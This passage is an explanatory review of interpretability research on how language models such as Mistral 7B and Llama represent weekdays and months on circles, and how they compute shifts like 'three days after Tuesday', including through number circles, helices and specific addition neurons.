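A model can represent weekdays and months on circles without being able to do arithmetic with them. GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing on weekday and month sums.

The two larger models make different kinds of mistake. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 are exactly one day too early, and it answers all seven questions with a shift of seven days incorrectly. Of its 19 wrong months, 17 are one month too early. A model that keeps the days in order but miscounts by one would make errors like these, though a straight line would explain them as well as a circle. Llama's errors seem to come more from repeating a few answers. Of its 20 wrong weekdays, 11 are "Tuesday" and 7 are "Thursday", and when the starting day is Thursday, all its wrong answers are "Tuesday".

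Engels and colleagues first checked that the circles appear in these prompts by plotting the two leading principal components of the activations at the token for the starting day or month. A circle is visible at many but not all layers of both Mistral and Llama. The shift comes before the day in the sentence, so the day's activation already contains information about the shift, which produces other patterns in the plots.

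### Moving the starting day around the circle

To test whether the model uses the circle, the team changed the day's position on it while the model was running. For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", moving the position from Monday to Friday should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday.

They first needed to find the circle in the activations for these prompts. They reduced each activation at the starting day's token to its top five principal components with a matrix $W$, and then fitted a second matrix $P$, the circular probe, that turns those five numbers into two. The probe's target for day $i$ is the point where that day would lie on a perfect circle,

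$$\text{circle}(i) = \big(\cos(2\pi i/7),\ \sin(2\pi i/7)\big),$$

and the fit minimises the total squared distance from these targets. For months, 12 replaces 7.

The intervention builds a new activation. For a new starting day $i'$ it is

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^{T} P^{+}\big(\text{circle}(i') - P W \bar{x}\big).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation at that token over all prompts. The bracket is the step, within the plane, from the average's position to the new day's position. The matrix $P^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $P$, converts that step back into five numbers, and $W^{T}$ converts those into a full activation. (The published formula has $\bar{x}$ inside the bracket, which can't be meant literally, because $\bar{x}$ has thousands of numbers and a point on the circle has two.)

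This formula sets every part of the activation outside the plane to its average. The model may also store the starting day outside the plane, where the original day could interfere with the new one, and averaging removes that information. The test is demanding because the later layers can then get the starting day at this token only from a point in the plane. That point comes from the label alone, and nothing is copied from a run on a prompt about the new day.

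Each of the 49 weekday prompts has six other possible starting days, and each of the 144 month prompts has eleven other possible starting months, so the experiment has 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions. The measure is the logit of the original correct answer minus the logit of the answer that the new starting day or month makes correct. Without an intervention, this difference is positive if the model favors the correct answer, and a successful intervention makes it negative.

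Engels and colleagues also replaced the whole activation at that token with the one from a run with the new starting day, which has roughly the largest effect any change there could have. In the early layers of both models, changing only the circle had almost the same effect on both tasks. It also usually worked better than copying only the five leading principal components from the other run, presumably because traces of the original day remained outside those components. The result is clearer for weekdays than for months. The effect disappears at around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt and later layers stop relying on the day's own token.

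A good fit for the circular probe isn't strong evidence that the days lie on a circle in calendar order. The average activations for the seven days can differ from their common mean in at most six directions, and the probe can combine up to five components. If most of the variation in those components comes from the day, a linear map can bring the days fairly close to a circle in almost any order.

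A second version of the experiment avoids this problem. It uses a plane at layer 8 found from the weekday cluster of the Mistral SAE, which was trained on general text, not on the arithmetic prompts. When Engels and colleagues projected the activations from the weekday prompts into that plane, the activations formed a circle. A probe within the plane has only two inputs, so it can't rearrange the days into a circle if they aren't already on something close to one.

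Interventions through the SAE's plane worked nearly as well. At layer 8 the average logit difference was −2.01, which means the new answer was typically about 7 times as likely as the original one. The probe fitted to the prompts themselves gave −2.58, or about 13 times as likely. The SAE's plane also worked better at other layers. When the team applied both layer 8 probes to the activations at layer 6 without refitting, the SAE's plane gave an average of −2.32, while the fitted probe gave 0.029, which means no preference for the new answer. I would give this experiment more weight than the fitted probe's slightly better score at layer 8, because it connects the circle found in ordinary text with the one that affects the answers. The team ran it only for weekdays in Mistral.

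Finally, they tried positions that no day occupies. At layer 5 of Mistral, they moved the point across a grid of 21 distances from the centre, from 0 to twice the normal radius, and 100 angles, for shifts of two, three, four and five days. At each position they recorded which day got the highest logit. They conclude from these results that the angle encodes the starting day. The results also bear on what the points between two days mean, as does their observation that "very early" and "very late" move a day towards its neighbours. A later section discusses both.

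### What the interventions leave open

Engels and colleagues found that the later layers of Mistral and Llama read the starting day or month from a position in a plane, and that changing the position changes the answer in the predicted way. In Mistral, where they tested a range of positions, the angle determines which day the layers read. Their conference summary calls the circle causal, which is less exact.

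The paper's abstract goes further, citing the experiments as evidence that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. That claim also depends on how the model applies the shift, but none of these interventions changes the shift or tracks what happens to it.

Several procedures would give the same results. To add two days, a model could rotate the angle by two sevenths of a circle. It could also use the angle to identify the day and then look up the answer in something like a table with 49 entries. Or it could convert the day to a number, add two, and correct for the wrap-around, as Feucht and colleagues found for months in Llama-3.1-8B. In each case, moving the starting day from Monday to Friday on the circle would move the answer from Wednesday to Sunday.

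### A second circle, for the answer

The team also traced how the model produces the answer. They ran pairs of prompts that differ only in the starting day or only in the shift, and copied the output of one part of the model at a time from one run to the other. Feed-forward layers first process the tokens for the shift and the starting day. A few attention heads (the separate units in a layer's attention part) then copy the results to the last token, where feed-forward layers produce the answer at around layers 20 to 25.

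The answer doesn't form an obvious circle in the leading principal components at the last token, because the activation there also holds the starting day and the shift. Engels and colleagues removed these with a method they call explanation via regression. They fitted each activation as a sum of one vector for the starting day and one for the shift,

$$x_{i,k} \approx u_i + s_k,$$

and examined what the fit left over.

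This works because the prompts pair every starting day with every shift. Suppose part of the activation depends only on the answer, $i + k$ modulo 7. For any starting day, the seven shifts give each of the seven answers once, so the average of that part is the same for every starting day, and likewise for every shift. $u_i$ and $s_k$ can therefore include only a constant from that part, and the rest stays in the remainder.

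In Mistral at layer 25, the answers lie in order around a clear circle in the two leading principal components of the remainder. A circle for the answer develops between layers 17 and 29 and accounts for a growing share of the activations. The attention heads don't seem to compute it, since adding the answer to the regression barely improves the fit in the most important heads before layer 25. In one head at layer 15, for example, it raises the share of the variation explained from 94% to 95%. In a head at layer 28, by contrast, the share rises from 39% to 73%.

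The evidence for this second circle is weaker than for the first, because the team didn't change the answer's position on it and check whether the output changed to match. The plot also groups the prompts by the correct answer, although Mistral gets only 31 of the 49 right. Engels and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers may compute the answer with trigonometry, as small networks trained only on modular addition do.

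### Other models and other concepts

Later researchers have found the weekday circle in more models, nearly all of them small. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reconstructs it in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL by averaging the activations for each day over many template sentences, such as "On Tuesday, she missed her train." In Llama, on sentences that give a clock time and a day, neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, where perfectly even spacing would be 51.4 degrees. Which day it is accounts for 96% of the variation in the plane of the circle. Gupta and colleagues agree that the seven days lie around the ring in order, but dispute that the ring is continuous.

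In Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with roughly 2 billion parameters, the spacing is much less even. An informal post, *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026), describes the activations at layer 20 of 26 for questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", taken at the last token and averaged by answer. Averaging cancels the effects of the starting day and the shift for the same reason as the regression does. The seven averages appear in order around a ring, but the gaps between neighbours range from 4.6% to 25.4% of the ring's length, whereas equal gaps would each be 14.3%. Because the spacing is so uneven, no affine map, and therefore no rotation, can send each average exactly to the next, at least within the plane of the picture.

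In the same post, the raw activations for all seven days had cosine similarities close to 1 with one another. Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at Anthropic, pointed out that a large vector common to all of them can hide their differences. Once the average was subtracted, the activations for neighbouring days were weakly similar and those for distant days pointed in opposing directions. The ring is therefore a small variation around a much larger shared part, and a comparison of raw activations could easily miss it.

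Whether a circle is the best description, rather than one of several that fit, is a harder question. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared candidate shapes directly. They start from a shape and work out how far apart the values would be on it. If a date is a number $y$ between 0 for 1 January and 1 for 31 December, two dates on a circle should be at a distance of

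$$d(y_i, y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(|y_i - y_j|,\ 1 - |y_i - y_j|)\big),$$

which is the length of the straight line between two points on a circle of radius 1. The wrap-around is in the minimum, which makes the last day of December a close neighbour of the first day of January. The method then looks for a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions in which the distances match these targets as closely as possible. The mismatch on activations held out from the fitting gives a score for the shape, and the researchers repeat this for seven shapes, including lines, half circles and separate clusters.

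Eight models received short texts about three people, each followed by a question whose answer is one of the names. For instance, three people took a bus on different dates, and the model has to name the one who went first. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and range from about 2 billion to 70 billion parameters.

| What the text mentions | Best-fitting shape | Number of models, out of 8 |
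|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Circle | 7 |
| Time of day | Circle | 7 |
| Calendar date, with a question about the season | Separate clusters | 8 |
| Historical event between 1900 and 2000 | Half circle | 6 |
| Length of a workshop | Line with logarithmic spacing | 8 |
| How often someone does something | Line with logarithmic spacing | 8 |

Circles appear for cyclic quantities but mostly not for quantities that only increase. Tiblias and colleagues describe the twentieth-century years studied by Engels and colleagues as U-shaped rather than circular, and the half circle for historical events agrees with that. The shape can also depend on the question, as the third row shows. With the same dates in the text, the activations at the end of the prompt form a circle if the model has to find the earliest date, and clusters if it has to find who was born in summer.

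The method can only compare shapes that the researchers propose, and the scores were often so close that it took 500 rounds of resampling to separate the best shape from the others. Random labels gave much worse scores, so the method doesn't find a circle in everything. The experiments cover dates and hours, so they support the month circle fairly directly and the weekday circle only by analogy. They also extend the evidence to a model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than any in which researchers have tested the weekday circle.

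Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether a model needs the subspace they found. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they added random noise to the first layer's activation at the date, but only within two dimensions that their method had picked out. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model relies on those two dimensions. The weekday interventions gave more specific evidence because they moved the answer to a particular new day, whereas adding noise can only show that something in the plane matters.

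A well-fitting circle doesn't guarantee accurate answers in these models either. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had the best-fitting circle for dates, but it named the right person 36% of the time, when chance was 33% with three names to choose from. Across the three Llama models that beat chance, a better fit did go with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

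## Is "three days after Tuesday" worked out as a rotation of the weekday circle?

Llama-3.1-8B, at least, probably doesn't work out "three days after Tuesday" by rotating the weekday circle. Feucht and colleagues found that it treats the starting day or month as an ordinary number, adds the shift, and converts the sum back into a day or month. It adds on circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10 and other divisors of 100 instead of 7 or 12.

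Rotation was still a reasonable guess, because small networks trained only on modular addition do rotate circles, and researchers have worked out in detail how. The interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could not show whether language models do the same, because they changed the starting day but not the number of days added.

### Turning by an angle that the prompt supplies

A network could store the matrix $R_3$, which turns every day by three sevenths of a circle, in its weights if every question had a shift of three. But the next prompt may contain "five", so the angle has to come from the activation of the shift. Suppose the model places the starting day at an angle $\theta_a$ on one circle and the shift at an angle $\theta_b$ on another. The answer belongs at the angle $\theta_a + \theta_b$, and the angle-addition formulas give its coordinates:

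$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

Tuesday is at 51.4 degrees, with coordinates (0.6235, 0.7818), and a shift of three is at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.9010, 0.4339). The formulas give

$$0.6235 \times (-0.9010) - 0.7818 \times 0.4339 = -0.9010,$$
$$0.7818 \times (-0.9010) + 0.6235 \times 0.4339 = -0.4339,$$

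which is Friday's position. To pick the answer, the network can take the dot product of this point with the position of each day. Friday scores 1, Thursday and Saturday 0.62, Wednesday and Sunday −0.22, and Monday and Tuesday −0.90.

Each term in the rotation formulas multiplies a number from the day by a number from the shift. Adding a vector for "three" to the day's vector cannot replace this multiplication, because the addition is a translation.

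Language models can multiply in at least two places. In attention, the model multiplies vectors from earlier tokens by weights that depend on the activations. Some models, including Llama, also have gated feed-forward layers, in which each unit computes two numbers from the activation and multiplies them.

### Clocks and pizzas in small networks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer whose only task was to add two numbers modulo 113. Transformers are the type of network that large language models use. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. It memorised these quickly, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly.

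Nanda and colleagues then found that the network places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, each number is $k/113$ of a turn ahead of the one before, so neighbours on the circle are usually not neighbours in counting order. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, it computes the cosine and sine of the sum's angle, $w_k(a+b)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Its score for a candidate answer $c$ is a weighted total of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies.

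A single circle would separate 113 possible answers poorly. The points are only 3.2 degrees apart, so when the right answer scores 1, the runner-up scores 0.998. Each of the five circles has a different frequency, which gives each number different neighbours, and only the right answer scores close to 1 on all five. The seven days of the week are far enough apart on a circle that one circle would be enough.

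The evidence for this account is strong. For frequency 14, one direction in the feed-forward layer holds roughly 45 times the product of the inputs' cosines minus 44 times the product of their sines. Because the two weights are nearly equal, this is close to a multiple of the cosine of the sum's angle. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and when Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this sum, the error on the task fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

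Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock algorithm and found that similar networks can learn a different one. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and, in one of them, held the attention weights constant, which removed an easy way to multiply. This network also arranged the numbers on circles, but it used a method they named the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two input points.

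For weekdays, the midpoint between Tuesday and "three" is (−0.139, 0.608), which lies at 102.9 degrees, halfway between their angles. Doubling that angle gives 205.7 degrees, which is Friday. "Six days after Saturday" is also Friday. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees and "six" is at 308.6, so their midpoint is at 282.9 degrees, directly opposite the first midpoint. Doubling 282.9 and subtracting a full turn also gives 205.7 degrees.

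All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer has two opposite slices of the circle. The network only has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Taking an absolute value does this, and ordinary units that output the larger of zero and their input can compute it, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$.

The pizza algorithm has trouble when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The score for a candidate answer is

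$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c),$$

and the first factor is 0.62 for Tuesday plus three but 0.22 for Monday plus three. The networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the network with constant attention, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. On each of those three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

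*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms carry out the same, more abstract procedure. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the network combines the circles until one candidate stands out. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 2 and 5, for example, determine its remainder after division by 10.

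The clock and pizza algorithms start from the same circles, so finding a circle in a network's activations doesn't show which algorithm the network runs. The small networks also had to learn modular addition to reduce their error. A language model, by contrast, learns from text in which ordinary addition is far more common than addition modulo 7, and it already needs some way to add.

### Ordinary addition on a helix

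Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. In GPT-J, the activations for the numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and they also drift steadily in one direction as the number grows. A point that goes round in a circle while it moves along a line traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each number's activation with

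$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{T}.$$

The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a fitted matrix that places the nine numbers in the model's activation space. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, a circle that the number goes around once per period. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 are at the same point, so the position gives the last digit.

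To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average. Copying the whole activation from a run with the right number raised it by 8.34, copying only its nine leading principal components raised it by 6.13, and using a fit with powers of $a$ instead of circles raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the method doesn't work with just any nine-number formula. But on integer division, multiplication and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the principal components, which suggests that the activations contain information about a number that the helix misses.

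In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum there, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a clock algorithm, but they admit they could not isolate the trigonometric step. They know that helices for $a$ and $b$ go in and a helix for $a+b$ comes out, but not whether the layers in between compute the angle-addition formulas.

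A model could add by translation on the straight part of the helix, moving six steps along the line to add 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use the circles because positions on the line are noisy, and their preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it used only the line.

### Where Llama combines the month and the shift

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months and the 24 hours of the day, such as "What month is six months after August?", with shifts of up to two full cycles. They also gave it ordinary sums such as "6+8=". The table shows the percentage of calendar and clock questions it answered correctly.

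| Questions about | Shifts within one cycle | Shifts beyond one cycle | Answers that don't wrap around | Answers that wrap around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.9 | 48.6 | 100 | 55.0 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 51.0 | 95.2 | 64.9 |
| Hours | 97.0 | 44.6 | 100 | 60.6 |

If the model used rotation, "four months after November" would be as easy as "four months after January". The gap between the last two columns suggests that this model still treats the cycles as having a beginning and an end. But questions that wrap around also tend to have larger shifts, so the errors could have other causes. The case against rotation therefore depends on evidence from inside the model.

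To look inside, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that finds a small set of directions holding one particular piece of information. Suppose the aim is to find where the starting month is stored. The researchers take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If they copy only the starting month from the October prompt into the April prompt, the answer should become December, two months after October. The copying changes the activation $h_o$ of the April prompt to

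$$h = h_o + R\left(R^{T}h_c - R^{T}h_o\right),$$

where $h_c$ is the activation of the October prompt and the columns of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions. The formula swaps the part of the activation along those directions and leaves the rest alone. The directions start out among the leading principal components, and training adjusts them until the model gives the predicted answer as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Feucht and colleagues ran this search separately for the starting day or month, the shift, and the answer, at every layer, with up to 8 directions for weekdays and months and up to 16 for hours and sums.

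At the last token, the search found the starting point and the shift just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, and the answer just after it. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the swap produced the predicted answer.

| Task | Starting point, before | Shift, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
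| Ordinary sums | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

The success rate for swapping the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points after layer 18. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs at that layer, and it does so at the same layer for weekdays, months, hours and plain addition.

A search that trains its directions can find some that work by accident. The 512 test pairs were new, but they reuse prompts from the training pairs, because all the pairs come from the roughly 70 of 98 weekday prompts that Llama answers correctly. The sharp change at layer 18 is more convincing than any single success rate, because the same search with the same amount of training failed on the other side of that change.

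If the model rotated the weekday circle, the circle should be present where the rotation happens. Feucht and colleagues looked for it with the circular probe of Engels and colleagues. They found a circle for the starting day or month at its own token throughout the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer is available from layer 18. The probe searches only the five leading principal components, so it could miss a faint circle. Swapping activations between calendar questions and sums gives better evidence.

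### Swapping "6+8=" and "six months after August"

August is the eighth month, so if the model adds the two numbers first, "six months after August" and "6+8=" should produce the same intermediate result. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the part of the activation that the search had identified as representing the answer from one type of prompt to the other.

Copying the model's internal representation of the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer February, because 14 is two more than 12. When researchers did this kind of copying at layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for weekdays, months and hours, and for months the rate was about as high as its ordinary accuracy. The model didn't answer 14 because later layers converted the number into a month, as they would have converted the sum from a calendar question.

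In the other direction, Feucht and colleagues copied the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model gave 14, the sum of 8 (for August) and 6. Across all the month questions, it gave either the predicted sum or the number 100 higher, such as 114, more than 60% of the time. Throughout, copying also made the higher number more likely, sometimes more likely than the predicted sum. They suggest that Llama never needs the hundreds digit for calendar questions, so the copied activation doesn't specify it. Copying from month questions never made the name of a month more likely.

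This experiment also shows that the month circle can't be holding the result at layer 18. "Seven months after February" and "nineteen months after February" both lead to September, so they would end at the same point on a circle of twelve months. But copying from questions like these produced different sums, 9 and 21, so the model hasn't yet removed the extra twelve at this layer.

In many of its mistakes on month questions, Llama adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into a month. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the correct sum came out in 63% of cases.

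### Which circles hold the sum

Feucht and colleagues then asked how the activation at layer 18 represents a number such as 14. They trained linear probes on ordinary sums to predict the cosine and sine of the sum's angle on a circle of each period from 1 to 150. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions, which the probes had not been trained on, the sums also lay on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

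For "six months after August", the circle with period 10 has 6 at 216 degrees and 8 at 288 degrees. The angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after a full turn, which is the position of both 4 and 14. April, the fourth month, and February, which corresponds to 14, therefore can't be told apart on this circle. On the circle with period 20, 6 is at 108 degrees and 8 at 144, and their sum, 252 degrees, is the position of 14 but not of 4. The smaller periods help separate the right answer from adjacent ones. When the researchers switched off two neurons that respond to whether the sum is odd or even, the model became more likely to choose an adjacent answer.

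The researchers steered the model to test whether it uses these circles. "Four months after March" normally leads to the sum 7 and the answer July. If the model uses the circles, setting its positions on them to those of 6 should change the answer to June. For each period $T$, the method keeps the current point's distance from the centre and moves the point to the angle $2\pi \times 6/T$. On average over the prompts, this moved the answer to the intended target for weekdays, months, hours and sums.

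Steering worked with the new point ten times as far from the centre as the original one. An intervention this strong may push the model well outside its usual range, and Feucht and colleagues take it as a sign that the circles at layer 18 don't fully determine the answer. Results also varied by prompt, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January".

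### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues searched the thousands of neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 18 for those that write mostly into the directions that hold the answer. For ordinary sums they found 28, about 0.2% of the total. With the same method, they picked out 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, all of them among the 28 except one hours neuron. They then set the output of the 28 neurons to zero, and in a separate test did the same to all the other neurons in that layer. The table gives accuracies in percent, for shifts within one cycle.

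| Task | No change | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary sums | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of what this layer does for these tasks. Without them, the model still does better than guessing, so other parts of it must also contribute. On ordinary sums, keeping only the 28 causes mistakes mainly when both numbers are large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cutoff missed neurons with long periods. In tests of other wordings, removing the 28 neurons roughly halved accuracy on "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?" and on a question about a deadline, although the model answered only 41% of the deadline questions correctly with the neurons intact.

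Each neuron in this layer computes two numbers from the activation and multiplies them, as the angle-addition formulas require. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one number depends on the starting point and the other on the shift. For example, in one neuron with period 5, one number is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is large when the shift leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The remaining neurons mix the starting point and the shift.

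The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes into the plane of the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with period 10 each contribute an arrow in the period-10 plane, and the arrows add up to one that points towards the position of 22. This has the same effect as rotating the position of 18 by four tenths of a turn. Unlike Kantamneni and Tegmark, Feucht and colleagues identify individual neurons that multiply a number from one input by a number from the other. However, a handful of neurons can approximate the correct angle without computing the formulas exactly.

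### What number is Monday?

Unlike months, weekdays have no agreed numbering, and the results for them are correspondingly messier. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from weekday questions into sums, the results were consistently 4 higher than they expected with Monday as 1. Llama seems to number the days from 5 for Monday to 11 for Sunday, so "three days after Tuesday" is 6 + 3 = 9, which is Friday. In the steering experiment, however, numbering Saturday as 0 worked best, and the researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

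The two numberings may agree. For weekdays, the researchers steered only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and 0 and 10 are at the same position on all of these. Steering to 0, 1 and 2 is therefore the same as steering to 10, 11 and 12. If Monday is 5, then 10 is Saturday, 11 is Sunday and 12 is Monday again, since 12 − 7 = 5.

The same arithmetic also produces sums that the three circles can't distinguish. With Monday as 5, "one day after Monday" gives 6 and "five days after Sunday" gives 16, which are at the same position on all three circles even though the answers are Tuesday and Friday. Llama gets 92% of the weekday questions right within one cycle, so it must also use something besides these circles. The ablation results make it fairly clear that Llama uses its addition neurons for weekdays, but it isn't known how it numbers the days or distinguishes 6 from 16.

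### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the later layers turn 14 into February. These layers might take the remainder after division by 12, but the model is bad at this when asked directly. On 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", with $a$ and $b$ up to 200 and $k$ from 2 to 100, its accuracy was low for most values of $k$, including 7, 12 and 24. Accuracy was still lower than on the calendar and clock questions when they restricted the sums to the same range. Engels and colleagues had found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also did little better than guessing on prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

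These models can therefore answer "three days after Saturday" without having a general procedure for remainders that the word "mod" would trigger. The later layers may store separate associations for each cycle, such as 13 with January and 14 with February. Text rarely connects 30 with June, so this would fit the fall in Llama's accuracy on months from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 12 to 24 and 31% beyond that. Nobody has tested this directly, and a remainder procedure that works only for small numbers would produce a similar decline.

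### What the weekday circle is for

These results are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, which moved the starting day on its circle before the model had combined it with the shift. A model that turns the day into a number and then adds the shift would respond to those interventions in the same way as one that rotates. The circle of answers appears late in both models, at layer 25 of Mistral and layers 22 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B.

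Llama-3.1-8B represents the day or month on the calendar circle at the start of the calculation and again near the end. In between, it represents a sum on number circles unrelated to weeks or years. The shift does in effect rotate the starting point, but on each of those number circles rather than on the calendar circle. The claim by Engels and colleagues that the calendar circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" is too strong for this model, since the step that produces the answer doesn't use them.

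### Do other models do the same?

Feucht and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold beyond Llama-3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found the number circles in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but only for ordinary sums. Models also tokenize numbers differently. Gemma-2-9B has a separate token for each digit, so it needs at least one extra step to combine them.

Engels and colleagues list every wrong answer from two other models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which allows a rough check. With shifts of one to twelve months, 66 of the 144 month questions stay within the calendar year and 78 wrap around. If a separate correction for wrap-around often fails, the mistakes should be concentrated in the 78 questions that wrap around.

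| Model | Correct without wrap-around, out of 66 | Correct with wrap-around, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Feucht and colleagues) | 66 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B (Engels and colleagues) | 66 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B (Engels and colleagues) | 60 | 65 |

Llama 3 8B, the immediate predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, has almost no trouble with wrap-around. Mistral does slightly worse on wrap-around questions, but seven of its 19 mistakes come from shifts of seven months. At that shift, it misses three of the five questions that stay within the year and four of the seven that don't. On weekday questions with shifts of up to four days, Mistral answers all ten that wrap around correctly and misses two of the other 18.

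The comparison isn't exact. The two teams worded their questions differently, and Engels and colleagues compared only the logits of month names, so a model could get credit for a month even if it would have written something else. Still, not all of these models have difficulty with wrap-around. The lack of difficulty in Llama 3 and Mistral doesn't show that they rotate the calendar circle, because a model that adds first and then reliably converts the sum to a day or month would do equally well.

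*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports intervention experiments on the same 49 combinations of weekday and shift in a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. The models answered 86%, 59% and 77% of these correctly, and 95%, 80% and 76% of 144 questions about a twelve-hour clock. Several families of models can therefore do these tasks well enough to study, but we can't tell from the accuracies whether they add first. Copying activations between "6+8=" and a month question, as Feucht and colleagues did, would test this directly.

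The calendar questions in these experiments also all count forwards. Feucht and colleagues left out questions such as "What month is four months before July?" and questions about how far apart two months are. Rotation handles a backward shift by turning the other way, wherever the year starts. A model that works with numbers can subtract 4 from 7 and get 3, for March, but for "four months before February" it gets −2, and there is even less basis in text for connecting −2 with October than for connecting 14 with February.

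## Do the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything to the model?

A model needs only seven positions to answer questions such as "three days after Tuesday", because they move the day by a whole number of days. A rotation of the circle and a lookup table give the same answers to these questions and differ only at the points between the days. If those points have meaning, turning Monday by half a step, about 26 degrees, gives something halfway between Monday and Tuesday, such as midnight or an even guess between the two days. If the model instead has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle, the halfway point has no meaning, and "rotation" is just a compact description of the table.

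To call the ring continuous, Gupta and colleagues require that some texts produce activations at the points between the days, and that moving an activation there changes what the model does next in the way an intermediate value would.

### The evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues' plots of the SAE clusters showed the names of the days bunched at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days except, in Mistral 7B, "weekend", which refers to both days and not to a moment between them. So they wrote phrases that ought to fall in between, such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected Mistral's layer 30 activations for these phrases into the plane in which the plain names of the days vary most. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next one. "Morning" and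 "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that the circles "respect a continuous notion of time". A ring with points all the way round would also strengthen their claim that the weekday feature doesn't split into one-dimensional parts, since a thin strip across it would contain fewer of the points.

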